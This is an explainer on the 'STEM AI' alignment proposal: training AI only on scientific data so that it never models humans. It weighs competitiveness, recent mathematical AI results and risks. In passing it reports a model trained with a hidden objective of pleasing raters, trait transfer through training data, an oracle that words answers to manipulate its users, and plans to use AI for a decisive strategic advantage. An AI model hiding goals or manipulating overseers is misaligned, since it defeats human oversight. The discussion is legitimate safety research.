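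The effect was fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard instruction that preceded every training example, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The transfer was weak if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it does this kind of training, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

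The student model in these experiments had also learned about wolves before it was trained on the numbers, so the lists changed how often it mentioned them rather than teaching it about a new animal. A STEM AI trained from scratch would have no such knowledge of people to build on, so these results are a stronger warning against retraining an ordinary language model on science problems than against starting from scratch.

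## Could it compete, and what could it be used for?

Training from scratch is the safer way to build a STEM AI, but it excludes most of the human writing that general AI models learn from. How much that loss matters determines whether the proposal is training competitive. In 2020, Hubinger thought the answer would depend on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with areas like language and robotics. Researchers had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he left open how well their methods would scale to difficult problems.

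Shah was more pessimistic in 2021, and said he would probably bet against an AI developing general STEM reasoning without learning it from people. Garrabrant replied that developers wouldn't have to discover everything by blind search, because they could build in some of what is known about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions. Shah agreed that this would help, but he expected any extra guidance to speed up training, which favors methods that take a lot of guidance from humans.

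### Systems trained on scientific data

AlphaFold shows how well the restricted approach can work. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment and on large databases of protein sequences. By 2022 it had predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Angelou, Tilli and colleagues, who surveyed scientific AI models in 2023 for a research program called AI Safety Camp, noted that AlphaFold could make accurate predictions even when its training data contained no similar structure. They also noted that its main constraint is its need for training data that people produce by hand, although its developers added to this data by using some of AlphaFold's own predictions.

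Progress in mathematics doesn't depend on laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, in January 2024. Its language model learned only from 100 million synthetic examples, which a program produced by drawing random geometric diagrams and working out what followed from them. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the best earlier program had solved 10. It is probably the closest anyone has come to building a STEM AI, but it can only do geometry.

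AlphaProof covered more of mathematics and relied more on material written by people. DeepMind first trained it on computer code and mathematical writing. A general language model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AlphaProof trained on these problems by trying to prove or disprove them. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal.

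AlphaProof's mixture was typical. Angelou and colleagues found that developers usually trained mathematical language models on general text first and on mathematics afterwards. One reason is that mathematicians write very little in formal languages. A textbook author will write that a result follows from Theorem 3.10 and leave the reader to work out how. Angelou and colleagues compared such a proof to a reference to a proof. A STEM AI that learned only from formal proofs would miss most written mathematics.

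### What the strongest mathematical systems learned from

In spring 2023, Angelou and colleagues judged that AI had made little practical difference to mathematicians and that no model could do research on its own. Both judgments are now out of date.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than n^c, for any fixed c. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of about exp(k(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant k. This equals n^(k(log n)^(1/3)), whose exponent grows with n and eventually passes any fixed c. OpenAI's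 proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker but still sufficient bound.

Neither proof seems to have come from anything like a STEM AI. A report in a Chinese science newspaper, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), says that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Claude is a large language model, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* used that term for an unreleased research version that had obtained a result about prime numbers that August. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, such models learn from trillions of words spanning much of recorded human knowledge.

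Less is known about the model behind OpenAI's proof. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, for ten other advances announced that summer. Mathematicians had made no progress toward the main results for at least a decade, and OpenAI said each problem cost under $2,000. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt but failed to solve.

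The clearest case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s and Anthropic has since formalized in a proof that Lean can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* attributes the work to a team of agents running a "general-purpose internal research model". They finished in a little under two weeks and produced about six billion output tokens. Ordinary language was useful even in this formal task. The agents kept a description in words of each theorem they needed, which made earlier results easier to find and reuse and led to a simpler proof.

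Hubinger asked how progress on STEM problems would compare with progress in language modeling, treating the two as separate. In mathematics they turned out to be largely the same, since the models that improved at language also became the best at mathematics. This hurts a STEM AI's training competitiveness. A company can spread the cost of a general model over customers who want software, letters and legal research as well as theorems, while a STEM AI's developers would have to recover the whole cost from science.

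These results fit Shah's bet but don't quite settle it. General models have also had far more money and computing power than systems like AlphaGeometry, so human text can't account for their whole lead. Formal mathematics is also becoming less scarce. If general models can formalize a proof as long as Wiles's in two weeks, they could write a large library of formal mathematics for a STEM AI to learn from, though its developers would then have to worry about what besides mathematics those models had passed on.

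Outside mathematics, whether a STEM AI could compete depends on the task. Du, in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, argues that language models, which attract most of the attention and investment, won't cure cancer on their own. For predicting a protein's shape, a large collection of measured structures is more useful than any amount of prose. A STEM AI could probably be training competitive for problems like this one, which have plentiful data and precise answers, but it probably isn't competitive at present for the whole job of a scientist.

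### Has the internet closed off the path?

A researcher who began a project on science models in late 2022 later argued in a forum post that developers could once have trained AI systems on formal data and kept them inside a STEM sandbox, but had done the opposite. Language models had already been trained on the internet and could plausibly simulate human life. The researcher concluded that helpful science assistants with no knowledge outside science were no longer possible without a dramatic change in how people build AI.

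That goes too far if it means that nobody can build a STEM AI. Existing models trained on the internet don't prevent anyone from training a new one without it, and O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data in 2025. It is much more convincing as a claim about competition, because a STEM AI would now have to win customers from general models that already do excellent mathematics.

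The same post disputed a more hopeful argument about which abilities AI would gain first. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had suggested that evolution did very little to optimize human brains for science, and more to optimize them for things like taking over the world. An AI with Einstein's talent for science should therefore, on his argument, be much easier to build than one with an equal talent for taking over the world. The post replied that both tasks draw on general problem-solving, much as driving a red car and driving a blue car draw on the same skill. AlphaGeometry is evidence that an AI can have a narrow ability without broader ones, but the broad scientific ability of AI in 2026 has mostly arrived together with its other abilities.

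### What would it be worth?

Even if a team managed to train a powerful STEM AI, the narrow range of uses that worried Hubinger would still limit its performance competitiveness. Even microscope AI might inform a chief executive's decisions, but a STEM AI could not, because most of those decisions concern people.

But Hubinger also thought that solving a few STEM problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring economic gains that "easily surpass" those from any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. Someone who wanted advanced AI for these benefits might find a STEM AI an acceptable substitute.

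A STEM AI looks more competitive with a general system when the slow steps are ones that neither can speed up. Suppose a hypothetical drug takes twelve years to develop, with four spent finding a molecule and eight on trials, approval and manufacturing. A STEM AI that found the molecule instantly would cut the total to eight years. A general system might do the same and save two more years by recruiting patients and preparing paperwork. The STEM AI would still save two thirds as much time as the general system, because neither can make patients respond to treatment faster.

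Other engineering is harder to separate from the human world. In a later forum thread about confining AI systems, one participant considered making faster computer chips. The AI would need to know in detail how existing factories work and what tools are for sale, and to discuss trade-offs between features with its users, preferably in English. A fully general system could also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The participant thought a confined AI could do at best a few extremely narrow parts of this work.

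The AI would have fewer uses as the restrictions on its training data got stricter. The thread was discussing a rule from the researcher David Dalrymple that training data should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws. Such data would reveal almost nothing about people. It would also leave out most of real industry, since chemical plants, for example, would look very different under other atomic laws.

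AlphaFold's success doesn't fully answer this objection. Angelou and colleagues described it as a narrow tool that recognizes patterns and suggests leads, while researchers still have to propose the explanations and test them. AlphaFold is enormously valuable because it is part of a system of laboratories, companies and hospitals that people run. A STEM AI could be very valuable in the same way, but only if its owners had access to such a system.

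### How a STEM AI differs from an oracle

A STEM AI that only answers questions may resemble an oracle, an AI confined to giving answers, which Nick Bostrom discussed at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Hubinger's section on STEM AI doesn't use the word. An oracle can act only by answering but may think about anything, whereas the definition of a STEM AI would allow it to run a laboratory, provided it thinks only about its science problems.

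An oracle could design a vaccine and also tell a health ministry how to persuade people to take it, while a STEM AI could only design the vaccine. The ability to persuade makes the oracle more useful but also more dangerous, because it could word its answers to persuade the ministry too. Developers could combine the restrictions and build a STEM AI that only answers questions. It would pose less risk of manipulation than an ordinary oracle, but people could ask it only about science and would still have to carry out every suggestion themselves.

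### It can't help align the next system

Many researchers hope to use the first advanced AI to help make the next one safe. Hubinger thought STEM AI did quite poorly by this standard, and that it was the only one of his eleven proposals that could not do alignment work at all. Aligning an AI with people involves thinking about people. A STEM AI's safety comes from never doing this, so using it for alignment would remove the reason to trust it.

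A STEM AI could not help with investigations like the one by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, whose model had the hidden objective of pleasing its raters. To help expose that objective, an AI assistant would need to think about what raters like and how a model might exploit it, which a STEM AI must not do. General language models don't have this restriction. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used one to write test questions for their study of filtered training data.

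Some safety research is mathematical, and a STEM AI could prove a theorem that a researcher had stated in abstract terms. The participant who raised the computer chip example doubted that this would achieve much, because no proposed solution to the alignment problem was held up by an unproven conjecture. The hard part is deciding which theorem would make a system safe for people, and the STEM AI can't help with that.

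An audience member at Garrabrant and Shah's conversation suggested that decision theory might be all an AI needed to think about AI safety. If so, a STEM AI could contribute a great deal without modeling humans. But developers would have to let it reason about agents, which both speakers had wanted to exclude.

Researchers could still use a STEM AI for safety research. The participant in the forum thread saw some merit in testing alignment methods on an AI that knows nothing about the human world, since a failed test would be less dangerous. But the results might not carry over to systems that understand people, the ones that most need aligning.

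### Technology that makes the problem worse

A STEM AI that can't help with alignment may still speed up the rest of AI. Hubinger warned that its inventions could make advanced AI systems much easier to build without making them more likely to be aligned. He linked this to the idea of a "vulnerable world" from Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A world is vulnerable if it contains such a technology and has no adequate way to stop people from using it.

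A STEM AI could behave perfectly and still make dangerous AI easier to build, for example by designing better computer chips. If training a dangerous AI costs $1 billion, only a few companies and governments can do it, and they might be able to agree on limits. If the new chips cut the cost to $10 million, thousands of organizations can afford it.

A STEM AI's discoveries could also be dangerous without a second AI. The researcher who thought the STEM AI path had closed also admitted underestimating the danger of a system simply producing new science. A model that can design a medicine may be able to design a poison, and it wouldn't need to understand people's minds to do so, because poisons act on the body.

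### Could it buy time?

Hubinger hoped that the gains from a STEM AI could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could challenge them. They could then invest heavily in aligning more useful systems before anyone else built them. Garrabrant saw a small but non-negligible chance that systems without human models could save the world. Shah would have bet against it, but with less than 99% confidence.

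The discussion after their conversation showed how much of this plan was unexplained. Ben Pace, who moderated the questions, suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have had many ways to gain power from them. Shah thought this would be hard for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Joe Collman, another participant, pointed out that taking control would not be enough, because the danger from AI would remain. Pace thought there might be more ethical routes, in which the inventors provide so much value that they end up in charge, but nobody worked one out.

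Hubinger also suggested directing a STEM AI toward technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The STEM AI would supply the scanners and computers, and the emulated people would do the thinking about human values. Hubinger said it was quite unclear whether this was possible or would help.

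Garrabrant described a similar plan, which he called silly and offered only to make the idea concrete. A STEM AI would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain-scanning technology. People could then run a literal version of HCH, an imaginary tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another. Amplification trains a model to approximate this tree, and Garrabrant thought running the actual tree would be a lot safer. Donald Hobson, a participant, asked why anyone would bother with the tree when emulated safety researchers could work for a hundred virtual years in five minutes of real time. The emulations would have to run about ten million times faster than ordinary people.

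Emulation would reintroduce human minds, but as separate programs that the STEM AI doesn't need to understand. That separation would be hard to maintain. To know whether a copy works, somebody has to compare its memories and behavior with the original person's, and the STEM AI could not safely do this. The STEM AI would also need to master neuroscience, one of the sciences most likely to teach it about people. Garrabrant himself said he couldn't give a good story for how a STEM AI would save the world under physics as it exists today.

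In another exchange about confined AI, a commenter objected that neither Hubinger nor Garrabrant nor anybody else had offered a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with a rival who builds an unrestricted AI the following year. Another participant replied that confinement might reduce performance so little that even selfish developers would choose it. But an AI that doesn't know about people, their economy or their language can't do many of the jobs that an unrestricted one can, which gives selfish developers a reason to refuse. The participant conceded that this might be a big concern, but still thought it worth testing how much a confined AI could do.

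The time available may now be less than a year. As 张 reported, Anthropic and OpenAI published their VP ≠ VNP proofs about four hours apart. A team that gave up human text would need a much longer lead than that to invent brain scanning, emulate a group of researchers and wait for their advice.

Even if a STEM AI couldn't save the world, Shah saw some value in pushing AI development toward tasks that need little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.
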